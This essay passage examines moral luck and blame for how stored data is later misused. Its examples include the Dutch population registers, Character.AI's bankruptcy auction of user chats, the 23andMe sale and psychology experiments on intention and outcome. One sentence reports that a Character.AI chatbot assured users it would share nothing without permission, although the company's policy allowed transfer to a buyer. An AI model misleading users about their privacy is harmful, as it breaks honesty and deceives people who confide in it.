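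The firms in cases A and B have the same safeguards, but those safeguards may be good or bad, so the cases could resemble either driver. If both firms did everything they reasonably could, B's managers are like Williams's driver and can regret the theft without being to blame for it. If both firms ignored a known security flaw for months, B's managers are like Nagel's driver, and A's managers are like the same driver on a day when the road was clear.

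Williams also discussed a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams thought only success could justify this choice, and that the painter couldn't know beforehand whether he would succeed. A start-up that stores people's conversations about their depression, hoping to discover a better treatment, is making a similar bet. But Williams accepted that the painter's family might have a complaint even if he became a great artist, and the start-up's users might have one even if it found the treatment.

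### Does bad luck add to blame?

Some philosophers accept that people can be responsible for things they don't control. In *Moral Luck and the Virtues of Impure Agency*, Margaret Urban Walker (1991) argues that nobody could depend on people who answered only for what they controlled, because much of what we need from each other goes beyond that. Suppose a woman's violent former husband finds her new address among the conversations stolen in B. The managers tell her that thieves did this and that they themselves behaved no worse than the firm in A. Even if all of this is true, she would be right to be furious. But she may be furious because they are refusing to help her, which is entirely within their control.

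Michael Zimmerman (2002), in *Taking Luck Seriously*, denies that luck affects how much blame anyone deserves. In his example, George shoots at Henry and kills him. Georg shoots at Henrik in exactly the same way, but a passing bird intercepts the bullet. Zimmerman says that George is responsible for more things than Georg, since he is responsible for a death, but not to any greater degree. On this view, if the firms in A and B were equally careless, their managers are equally blameworthy, even though B's managers are to blame for their carelessness and for the exposure of a million people's conversations, while A's managers are to blame only for their carelessness.

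This distinction explains why it sounds wrong to say that the managers in A and B have the same things to answer for. It also has an uncomfortable consequence, which Zimmerman accepts. If Georg would have fired but a sneeze stopped him, he is as blameworthy as George, although we can't blame him for anything he did.

In *Luck and Desert* (1986), Norvin Richards explains the appearance of moral luck differently. We can't directly see how careless people are, so we judge them by what happens. The theft at B would justify suspecting its managers more than A's, but only until somebody inspected both firms. If both had the same unpatched software, anyone who still judged B's managers more harshly would need another reason.

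Perhaps luck changes only what people have to repair. Jeremy Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, describes two drivers named Fate and Fortune who both look away from the road at a shop window. Fortune drives on safely, but Fate hits a motorcyclist and leaves him disabled for life. The law makes Fate pay an enormous sum, although both drivers were equally inattentive. It isn't obvious why Fate should bear the whole cost, and compulsory insurance in effect spreads such costs across careful and careless drivers.

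This is the most useful answer for a firm. Even if nobody thinks worse of B's managers than of A's, only B's managers have to tell users what the thieves took, help those in danger and pay for losses. A duty to repair can exist without fault. A firm that took good care of its logs still chose to keep them and benefited from doing so, while its users had no say in how it protected the logs.

### Forgetting about the logs

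Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. It lies between intending a harm and merely causing it. Bob, the father who fed his children a rotten hamburger because he wasn't paying attention, was negligent.

Philosophers disagree about whether people who kept records in good faith deserve blame for their later misuse, since they didn't know they were contributing to harm. George Sher (2009), in *Who Knew?*, describes Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. This normally takes a few minutes, but a long dispute with the school delays her, and she forgets about the dog until she returns to find it unconscious. She never decided to risk the dog's life. Sher thinks she is responsible anyway, while Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance.

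An engineer who set a log store to keep everything forever and never thought of it again is like Alessandra. On Zimmerman's view, to blame anyone we would have to find an earlier moment when somebody knowingly neglected to check. Companies often have such a moment, as when somebody declined to pay for a yearly review, or read a warning and closed it. A firm also has less excuse for forgetting than Alessandra does, because it can put a deletion date in its software.

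In American law, the best-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Hand said that the owner's duty depends on whether

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that encrypting a log store costs $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million theft from 2% to 1%. The precaution saves an expected 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000, so a firm that doesn't take it is negligent. That is true in A as well as in B, although in practice only B's users will have a reason to sue.

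The formula works only for harms that somebody could have foreseen, and whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how we describe it. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), oil leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour, caught fire and burned a wharf. The judges decided that the ship's charterers did not have to pay for the fire, because they could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but that was a different kind of damage. In B, nobody could have predicted which gang would steal the data or when, but theft is a known risk of storing data. The owners of a website that hosted holiday photographs in 2003 could also have foreseen theft, but it is less clear that they should have foreseen software that identifies strangers from their faces.

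### The Dutch population registers

Dutch towns recorded their residents' religion from the nineteenth century, and in the late 1930s the government introduced a new system with a card for each person. The officials behind it wanted to simplify local administration and help social research, according to *The Dark Side of Numbers* (William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, 2001). After Germany invaded in 1940, the registers and a related system of identity cards helped the occupiers find Jews and Roma and deport them to death camps. Seltzer and Anderson put the death rate among Jews at 73% in the Netherlands, 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

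The registers don't explain all of this difference. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the Netherlands with France, emphasise that the German police had much more control over the deportations in the Netherlands. Help with hiding also came late there, after the Germans had deported many people. Marnix Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, points out that survival varied widely between Dutch towns and draws attention to how fiercely the German security police hunted people in hiding. Every town had a register, so the registers can't explain why more Jews survived in some towns than in others, but they may still have made the deportations easier everywhere.

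The occupiers also collected new data. In January 1941 they ordered Jews to register themselves, and about 160,000 people did, including some with only one or two Jewish grandparents. The older registers probably contributed to this compliance too, since there seemed little point in hiding information the town hall already had.

The officials of the 1930s did not intend any of this, but whether they should have foreseen it depends on the date. In 1850 it would have been hard to imagine that a list of Protestants, Catholics and Jews could endanger anyone's life. By 1938 a neighbouring government was openly persecuting Jews, and keeping everyone's religion on a card was riskier than it had been when the practice began. Continuing to keep old records is also a decision, and it can be unreasonable even if the people who first collected them acted in good faith.

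Jacobus Lentz, who ran the national inspectorate of population registers, helped to create the card system before the war. Under the occupation he designed an identity card that was very hard to forge and helped to organise the registration of Jews. A Dutch court sent him to prison after the war. We can condemn what he did after 1940 without the idea of moral luck. But a Swedish official with the same character and an equally good filing system would not have had to make the same choices, because Germany didn't invade Sweden. Nagel used a similar example, of a man who might have become a concentration camp officer if he hadn't left Germany for Argentina in 1930. Zimmerman's view implies that such people may be as blameworthy as those who did the harm.

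### Falkvinge's argument

Rick Falkvinge, the founder of Sweden's Pirate Party, uses the Dutch registers in *It doesn't matter why data is collected* to argue that the reason for collecting data is irrelevant. He accepts that the people who collect it may be sincere, but argues that their promises about how they will use it protect people only while they control it, and that they will eventually lose control. If a company goes bankrupt, a liquidator has to sell whatever will raise money for its creditors. A new government may find other uses for its predecessor's files, and thieves or an army may take them. Because the new holder decides what to do with the data, Falkvinge concludes that we should judge data collection by the worst possible use of the data.

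This is a strong argument against relying on a firm's stated purpose, but Falkvinge overstates it. He says the worst case is "more likely than not", and later that people's data will be used against them "with mathematical certainty". Those are different claims, and neither follows from the examples. If, as in the earlier log example, a store of records has a 2% chance each year of reaching somebody who uses it against the people in it, the chance that this happens within *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

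| How long the keeper holds a record | Chance of harmful use |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 18% |
| 35 years | 51% |
| 100 years | 87% |

The chance approaches certainty only if the keeper never deletes anything and the yearly risk doesn't shrink towards zero. A service that always holds the latest 90 days of conversations will probably lose some of them one day, but it is very unlikely to lose any particular conversation. So the calculation supports Falkvinge's argument much more strongly for permanent archives than for short-lived logs.

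Records can also change custody or purpose without harming anyone. Falkvinge complains that Sweden has kept a blood sample from every baby born since 1975 for research into an inherited disorder, and that prosecutors later realised they could demand samples for criminal cases. In a reply to a reader, he explains that the police test samples from people they already suspect and don't search the whole collection. This use has not affected most Swedes. In 2005 Sweden also changed the law temporarily so that the samples could help identify people who died in the Indian Ocean tsunami. Sweden hadn't collected them for that purpose, but this use was hardly against the interests of the dead or their families.

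Even where Falkvinge is right about the risk, the purpose of collecting data matters because it determines what one needs to collect. He says that the Dutch recorded religion to make sure that everyone had a place of worship nearby. If so, they needed only the number of Catholics, Protestants and Jews in each district, not a card with each person's name and address. Purpose also matters to blame, though if harm were certain, a keeper who knew this could not plead good faith, since he would be knowingly exposing people to it.

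### Character.AI's chats

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters, and some have posed as therapists. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). One of its main assets was a platform full of its users' conversations.

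The company had given users inconsistent information about those conversations. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the company's privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if somebody bought the business, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. A chatbot told users who asked about privacy that it would share nothing without their permission. The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer. The office asked the company to show how earlier versions had dealt with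 a sale and how it had told users about the changes. If the July update introduced or widened the right to transfer conversations, people who had confided in the service before then have a much stronger complaint.

The states intervened two days after the bankruptcy filing. A coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse safety measures the company had adopted voluntarily (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). According to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), the states urged the court to order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale, and the court did so. An official notice of 18 November gave the job to the lawyer Lucy Thomson (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026).

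By then Character.AI had an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm set up one day before Character.AI chose it. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected. The Illinois Attorney General says the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given some users. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data when users asked, and it could resell the data. The judge let the bid open the auction on condition that the company named the backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

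Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence that covers some of the technology but no chat histories. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement, denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that the conversations will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer, and that the buyer is committed to Character.AI's privacy standards. The sale still needs approval from Judge Brendan Shannon, who will hold hearings on 7 and 8 December.

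Leaving out minors' accounts addresses one of the states' main objections, but it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. It also doesn't cover everything the company made from minors' conversations, because the sale includes its models. Jones points out that Character.AI trains its models on users' interactions, and that deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has learned from it.

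No evidence so far suggests that Character.AI collected people's conversations in order to auction them. In that respect, its case fits Falkvinge's argument well, since bankruptcy turned records the company kept to run a service into something it could sell to pay its debts. But unlike the theft from the firm in B, the transfer resulted partly from the company's own decisions. Its managers looked for buyers, rewrote the privacy policy during the search, and proposed terms that left the buyer free to ignore it. Even if they collected the conversations in good faith, those decisions need their own justification.

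### Can earlier promises bind a buyer?

The most direct reply to Falkvinge is that a court can make the new owner keep the old owner's promises. Something like this happened with 23andMe, a DNA-testing company with about 13 million customers that went bankrupt in 2025. Attorneys general from 27 states and the District of Columbia made a point similar to Falkvinge's, writing that "good intention will not protect this data", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt 23andMe Needs Security Examiner for Data, 27 States Say* (2025). More than 30 states at first objected to the sale, but in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the $305 million sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder Anne Wojcicki.

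23andMe had warned customers in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that a buyer of the business might acquire their data, and had said that the statement would continue to apply. The new owner agreed to keep this policy, including the right to delete an account. It also promised not to share personal information with insurers and accepted limits on reselling the business. About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy. The buyer accepted almost none of these duties in the terms that the states attacked in the Character.AI case.

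Still, the 23andMe customers did not get everything that Neil Richards, the law professor who served as ombudsman in their case, wanted. He could not be certain that the sale was consistent with the company's promises, since other pages of its website had assured customers that they controlled their genetic data. He recommended asking each customer for consent before the transfer. Failing that, the new owner could hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed. His weakest option was to notify customers and remind them that they could delete their data, though those who had died or changed their email addresses would never see the message. The parties agreed to something closest to this last option.

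*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, traces the ombudsman's role to Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to sell its customers' information, then tried to sell it when the business failed in 2000. The information included children's names and birthdays. The Federal Trade Commission sued, then agreed to a settlement that allowed a sale with conditions. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed, so the data was never used against anyone. Congress created the ombudsman in 2005 to prevent similar cases.

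The Harvard note argues that the ombudsman hasn't achieved this. Companies have an incentive to avoid one, because the fees and any restrictions on the data leave less for creditors. The median ombudsman spends about 30 hours on a case, many reports copy passages from earlier ones, and judges don't have to follow them. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, its ombudsman suggested that Barnes & Noble get customers' consent before taking certain data. Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction", because most people wouldn't answer. If that is true, much of the transaction's value depended on customers not objecting.

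Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how far a buyer is bound when nobody negotiates special terms. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that Character.AI's buyer would have to follow the earlier privacy policy, but could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for some incentive. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is more pessimistic. EPIC's *AI Weekly* quotes Schroeder describing bankruptcy as a "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" situation. The 23andMe sale shows that bankruptcy doesn't have to work that way, but that sale depended on a buyer who wanted to continue the business and on many states willing to go to court. A small company's bankruptcy may attract neither. A contract also wouldn't have restrained the thieves in B or the German occupiers.

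### How blame divides

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, so the later user's guilt does not reduce the blame the first keeper deserves. If ten people push a car over a cliff with a man inside, each of them is guilty of murder. Courts have to divide damages into shares that add up to the whole, because the victim should be paid only once, but blame doesn't have to be divided this way. If the firm in B left its log store open, it is fully to blame for its carelessness, and the thieves are still fully to blame for their crime.

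A person can also be to blame for making harm possible when someone else freely chooses to do it. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders escaped at night from an island while their guards were in bed, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the guards could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care, although the boys had acted freely, because boys escaping from an island were likely to do this. The same reasoning applies to a firm that stores intimate conversations behind a weak password, but not to a town clerk who kept records in 1850 and had no reason to expect an occupying army ninety years later.

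Blame also depends on what the keeper does when the danger arrives. A firm that resists thieves and promptly warns its users bears little blame beyond that for any earlier carelessness. One that willingly hands over its records takes part in the later use, as Lentz did. A seller usually falls between the two, because it chooses the buyer and can write restrictions into the contract. If Character.AI's buyer sold people's conversations to an insurer or a blackmailer, the buyer would be the main wrongdoer. But Character.AI's managers would share the blame if they could have insisted on a ban on resale and chose a higher price instead.

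## How do people judge cases that differ only in intention or only in outcome?

Nagel's problem about moral luck depends on a claim about what most people think of his careless driver. Defenders of double effect make a similar claim about the two bombers. Psychologists test such claims with vignettes, short stories that differ only in what somebody wanted, believed or caused.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two drunk drivers who skid on the same winter roads in Massachusetts. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits a girl playing in the snow and faces two and a half to 15 years in prison. Their driving was equally bad, so Cushman suspected that people use different facts to judge wrongness and punishment.

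### Four questions about a burned hand

In one of Cushman's vignettes, Jenny is in a sculpture class and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or wants only to weld the metal. She either thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand or thinks nobody will get hurt. Her partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. These alternatives combine to make eight versions, and Cushman wrote eight stories with this structure. Four groups of 160 website visitors read one version of each story and answered one question about it on a seven-point scale. The first group rated how wrong the behaviour was, the second whether it was permissible, the third how much blame the person deserved, and the fourth how much punishment.

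The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each of the three facts explained. The rest came from combinations of these facts and from noise.

| Question | What the person believed | What the person wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

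The outcome hardly affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility, but it mattered a good deal for blame and punishment. It affected punishment almost as much as blame, which suggests that people weren't merely using "blame" to mean "cause", as when we blame rain for a cancelled picnic, since "punishment" has no such second meaning.

Belief counted for more than desire in every row. Cushman finds this intuitive, because if I serve a guest a cake I believe is poisonous, I do wrong even if I have no wish to hurt anyone. So people who say that "intention" matters may largely mean foresight, which a well-meaning firm can have too. But the percentages depend on how sharply the stories differ. Jenny either expects a burn or expects no injury, while the engineers in case A know only of a small chance of theft.

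In a further experiment, Jenny's partner always got burned. If the partner let go in time, they then picked up a different piece of hot metal and were burned by that. When Jenny had been trying to burn her partner's hand, people blamed her less in this version than when nobody got burned, although she had behaved in exactly the same way. Cushman's explanation is that people judge in two ways at once. They start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and they also start from an action and consider what the person intended. When there is a harm that Jenny didn't cause, people clear her of causing it and give less weight to her intention, whereas when there is no harm, they have only her intention to judge.

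Case D has a similar structure, because the managers planned one harm and thieves caused another. People might therefore blame the managers in D less than those in C, even though only the users in D suffer. But Jenny had nothing to do with the second piece of metal, whereas the managers in D collected the conversations that the thieves stole. People may therefore see these managers as a cause of the harm too.

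### Attempts and accidents

Some studies vary only belief and outcome. In a vignette reported by MIT News, a woman touring a chemical factory makes coffee for a friend and adds white powder from a container labelled "toxic". The powder is sugar, and the friend is fine. Most people would condemn her, but patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, judged her by the harmless result.

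Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction*, scanned people's brains as they judged stories of this kind. Participants condemned people who tried and failed to cause harm, and these failed attempts produced the strongest response in the right temporoparietal junction, a region that helps people think about what others believe. Cushman adds that the scans showed signs of mental conflict when participants judged accidents, as one would expect if the harm inclined them to blame the person but the person's innocent belief inclined them not to. The scans may help explain how people reach these judgments, but they can't show whether the judgments are correct.

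According to Tsoi (2018), young children judge mainly by outcomes, and only older ones judge accidental harm less harshly. Cushman thinks adults have learned to judge by intention as well but still judge by outcomes, so caring about outcomes isn't just childish. Sympathy for victims may help to explain why adults still do so. Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017) found in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* that the severity of people's judgments varied with activity in a brain network linked to empathy for pain. If sympathy does have this effect, readers may judge the managers in case B more harshly after a news report that describes one frightened woman than after one that gives only the number of stolen accounts.

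### Good decisions that end badly

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. To demonstrate it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

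Across all matched pairs of cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 higher than those that ended badly. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the effect.

The study gave the risk as 8% to rule out a different error, hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that once people know what happened, they overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. A reader who knows the risk was 8% is unlikely to make that mistake, but can still judge the doctor more harshly because the patient died.

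People also judge a decision by what would have happened if the decider had chosen differently. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300 on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30.

| What he chose | What the wheel showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
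| The safe $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| The safe $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

A firm that keeps short pseudonymised logs is like the man who takes the $200. A reviewer may think the firm's choice was too cautious if no thief comes all year, but wise if one does.

Twenty students are a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a bigger gap than in the original study. Even among the 44 people who said they shouldn't consider the outcome, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96, respectively.

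Those 44 were only about 6% of the participants, though. On a five-point scale where 5 meant they should "definitely" take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4. Some may have thought the question was about the possible outcomes the doctor had to weigh in advance. If not, most participants disagreed with the standard that makes this effect a bias. They may be wrong, but unlike the seven students, they didn't break their own rule.

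Baron and Hershey think a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decider knew. This is why governments hold inquiries into space-shuttle accidents and not into policies that turn out well. Relying on the outcome is a bias only when the judge already knows everything relevant that the decider knew.

### Two mothers and two toymakers

People who read only one ending can't compare it with a case in which the same decision led to a different outcome. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, therefore compared people who read one story with people who read two. In one story, Anna fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand beside it, and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. When she comes back, he has drowned. In the other, Beth does the same, but her son is still standing beside the bath when she returns.

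Among 196 people who each read one story, those who read about Anna gave harsher ratings for wrongness, blame and punishment. Another 95 people read both stories, and most rated the mothers equally. Kneer and Machery then had 320 people compare two toymakers who don't test their paint, though its supplier has a history of lead problems. John's puppets fatally poison three children, while Frank's turn out to be free of lead.

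| Question | Same rating for both mothers | Same rating for both toymakers |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 89% | 89% |
| How blameworthy? | 87% | 83% |
| Permissible? | 96% | 90% |
| How much punishment? | 64% | 55% |

Kneer and Machery conclude that Nagel's puzzle doesn't arise for wrongness or blame, because very few people have the intuition that creates it. A large minority would punish the unlucky person more, but this isn't puzzling if punishment also serves purposes such as deterrence.

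The figures for blame conflict with Cushman's, which were closer to those for punishment. This may be because Cushman asked how much "blame" somebody deserves, whereas Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" somebody is. They report that other researchers' unpublished results also show that outcomes matter more when people are asked about "blame". Perhaps "blame" makes people think of what they would say to Anna, while "blameworthy" makes them think of what she did.

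To find out why people who read only one story judge Anna more harshly, Kneer and Machery asked 566 others about the danger. Those who read about Anna put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read about Beth. Both groups thought the mother had known similarly little, but the first group agreed more strongly that she should have believed an accident was likely. So the drowning made the accident look more probable, which made Anna look more negligent. In the toymaker study, these changes in perceived probability and negligence statistically accounted for the whole effect of the outcome on wrongness and blame, but only part of its effect on punishment.

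According to Nobes et al. (2023), most research in this field varies intention and outcome but leaves out negligence. This omission matters when comparing cases A and B, because a person who hears only about B will probably guess that its safeguards were poor. Hindsight can't fully explain the effect of outcome, however, because Aiyer's participants had to state the 8% risk correctly before they could rate the doctor, and they still judged him more harshly because of the death.

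### Is an effect that disappears a mistake?

Kneer and Machery compare the harsher judgment of Anna to a misreading of "The horse raced past the barn fell". The sentence sounds ungrammatical at first, but competent speakers accept it once they see that somebody raced the horse past the barn. Similarly, people judge Anna too harshly at first and correct themselves when they see Beth. About three quarters of people agreed with the general principle that two people who differ only in luck are equally blameworthy.

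But reading both stories may distort judgment too. Participants who get two nearly identical stories can guess that the researcher is interested in consistency, and some of Baron and Hershey's students admitted to repeating earlier ratings from memory. Kneer and Machery always put the bad ending first, so people may have rated both mothers harshly because reading about a drowned boy had made the danger vivid. We can't tell from equal ratings whether people had been too hard on Anna or too easy on Beth.

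When people read both stories, most stopped rating Anna more harshly, perhaps because they realised that she knew no more than Beth when the phone rang. This counts against another defence of the harsher judgment, that a drowning is evidence that the boy was likely to climb into the bath. People who read both stories still have that evidence, since one boy climbed in and the other didn't, so if they had been relying on it, they should have kept rating Anna more harshly.

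A defender of moral luck could also say that considered answers to a questionnaire are the wrong evidence. Williams's lorry driver might sincerely tell a researcher that he is no worse than a driver who happened to hit no one. If his friends would still think less of him for shrugging off the death he caused, then luck affects how people treat each other, whatever they say in surveys.

The experiments are good evidence that most people don't endorse a difference in wrongness between the two mothers. Calling the difference a mistake also assumes that people judge better when they compare cases. This is easy to accept for the probability estimates, because 59% and 47% can't both be right for two mothers with the same information. It is harder to accept for punishment, because many people who saw both cases together still wanted to punish the mothers differently.

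Regulators rarely get to compare such cases, because they investigate firms like the one in B and never hear of firms like the one in A. This usually puts them in the position of people who read only about Anna. Before setting a fine for carelessness, a regulator could ask how much it would have fined the same firm if an inspector had found the weakness before any thief did.

### When disapproval comes first

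Joshua Knobe published an experiment in 2003 on how people use the word "intentionally". A company's chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment, and most people say he harmed it intentionally. When the programme helps the environment instead and he says the same thing, most people say he did not help it intentionally. This difference is called the Knobe effect. As Cushman summarises it, people think foreseeing a side effect is enough to make it intentional when they blame the agent, but not when they would have praised him.

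This is a problem for any argument that infers a moral verdict from an intention. Suppose a director lengthens a retention period to save money on repairs, knowing that this will make users less safe. A critic says the director acted wrongly because he intentionally exposed users to danger. If the critic wouldn't have called the side effect intentional had it made users safer, then the critic already disapproved of it before judging it intentional.

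Defenders of double effect can reply that their doctrine is about what people aim at, not how we use the word "intentionally". The director clearly wasn't trying to expose users, and he wouldn't have thought his plan had failed if they had stayed safe. This reply helps less with the problem of closeness, where people disagree about what the terror bomber aims at.

Outcomes can also influence what people believe about someone's state of mind. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this "backwards inference". Kneer and Machery found little sign of it, but their stories state what each mother believed. Users of the firm in B don't know what its managers were thinking, so after the theft many may decide that the managers never cared about them.

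### Ten societies

Most of this research used American or other Western participants. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, put similar stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers. The stories were about hitting somebody, poisoning a village well, taking another person's bag and breaking a food taboo. In one version of the bag story, for instance, a man steals the bag, and in another he mistakes it for his own. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much the person should be rewarded or punished, and what others would think of him.

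Overall, a bad intention or motive multiplied the odds of a rating one step more severe by about five. It multiplied them by 20 for theft, seven for the poisoned well and 1.5 for the food taboo. Intention made the most difference in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

The result for Yasawa may partly reflect what people are willing to say. Anthropologists have found norms in the Pacific against speculating about other people's reasons, and someone who follows such a norm may ignore a stranger's description of a thief's thoughts when rating the theft. But people in Yasawa excused a man who hit somebody in self-defence, or to reach a bucket to put out a fire. In every society studied, people gave some weight to why a person acted.

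The blog post *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* criticizes the study for "serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses". The sample averages about 32 people per society, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in any one of them. Even so, it would be rash to assume that a chat service's users worldwide give intention the same weight that people in Los Angeles do.

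### An experiment with cases A to D

None of these stories is about stored data, but psychologists could use the same method on the four invented cases. Each participant would read one case and rate how wrong the firm's decision was. Every case would have the same safeguards and the same 2% chance of theft. In C and D, participants would also read that the managers mistakenly believe they can open the conversations. Otherwise people might condemn C just because its managers were more likely to do harm.

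If A, B, C and D stand for the average ratings, then

effect of intention = (C + D)/2 − (A + B)/2

effect of outcome = (B + D)/2 − (A + C)/2.

Suppose the average wrongness ratings on a seven-point scale were 2.0 for A, 2.6 for B, 5.4 for C and 5.6 for D. These numbers are invented, but they resemble Cushman's pattern. The effect of intention would be 5.5 − 2.3 = 3.2, and the effect of outcome would be 4.1 − 3.7 = 0.4. The theft would add 0.6 to the rating of the well-meaning firm but only 0.2 to that of the malicious one. Other groups would rate blame and punishment. If they blamed D's managers less than C's, their judgments would resemble those of Jenny when her partner picked up the other piece of metal.

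Another group would read all four cases in random order, to test whether the outcome still mattered to people who could compare them. Everyone would also estimate how likely the theft had seemed beforehand. If people who read B or D gave an estimate above 2%, hindsight would be affecting them even though that figure was stated in the text.

All four firms store the conversations, so these comparisons can't test whether people object to storage itself. That would require a fifth case, in which the service keeps nothing. If people rated A as worse than this case, even though nobody in A meant any harm and none occurred, they might be objecting to storage or only to the 2% risk. A sixth case, with storage but no possibility of theft, would show which. To test Scanlon's idea that the managers in C wrong users by misleading them, researchers could add a version of C in which the login page announces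 the managers' real purpose, and see how far the ratings fall.

### What a majority can settle

Surveys can disprove a philosopher's premise. For example, some people rated Anna and Beth the same, which contradicts the claim that everyone thinks worse of the unlucky driver. Surveys can also discredit a judgment by showing where it came from, as when people judge a firm harshly because they overestimate how likely the theft was.

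Moore held that whether an act is wrong depends on its actual result, and he treated blame as a separate question. Cushman's participants, by contrast, let the result affect blame but largely ignored it when they judged wrongness. So Moore can't claim to be describing how people ordinarily use "wrong" and "blame". But he never thought that a theory of right and wrong had to match common opinion, and he could answer that people are mistaken about wrongness, just as they can be mistaken about probability.

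Counting people's answers would not refute him, and the result would depend on where researchers asked. The majority view on how much a thief's intention matters would differ between Los Angeles and Yasawa, and neither majority would give people in the other place a reason to change their minds. People can also agree because they share an interest or a prejudice. If nearly everyone in a town thought employers were entitled to read their servants' letters, the servants would still have good reason to complain.

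## When is deleting records, or never keeping them, wrong?

Losing a record can hurt people, although most of the complaints so far have come from people whose records were kept, and the firms in cases A to D all store conversations. In 2010 the British Home Office destroyed the landing cards of people who had arrived from the Caribbean after the Second World War. Over the next few years, new rules required residents to prove they were entitled to work, rent a home or use the health service. Many people who had lived in Britain legally since childhood had no papers. Some lost their jobs, and officials wrongly detained or deported others.

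The Home Office said it had destroyed the cards to comply with data protection law, and that the cards proved only when someone had arrived, not that the person had stayed. A former official told The Guardian that staff had used them to check arrival dates. Destroying the cards left people without proof, though the reason was respectable, just as the Dutch officials of the 1930s kept records for harmless reasons and made a later persecution easier. Whether the British officials were at fault depends largely on whether they asked who might still need the cards. Data protection law exists to benefit the people in the records, and these people would have wanted the cards kept.

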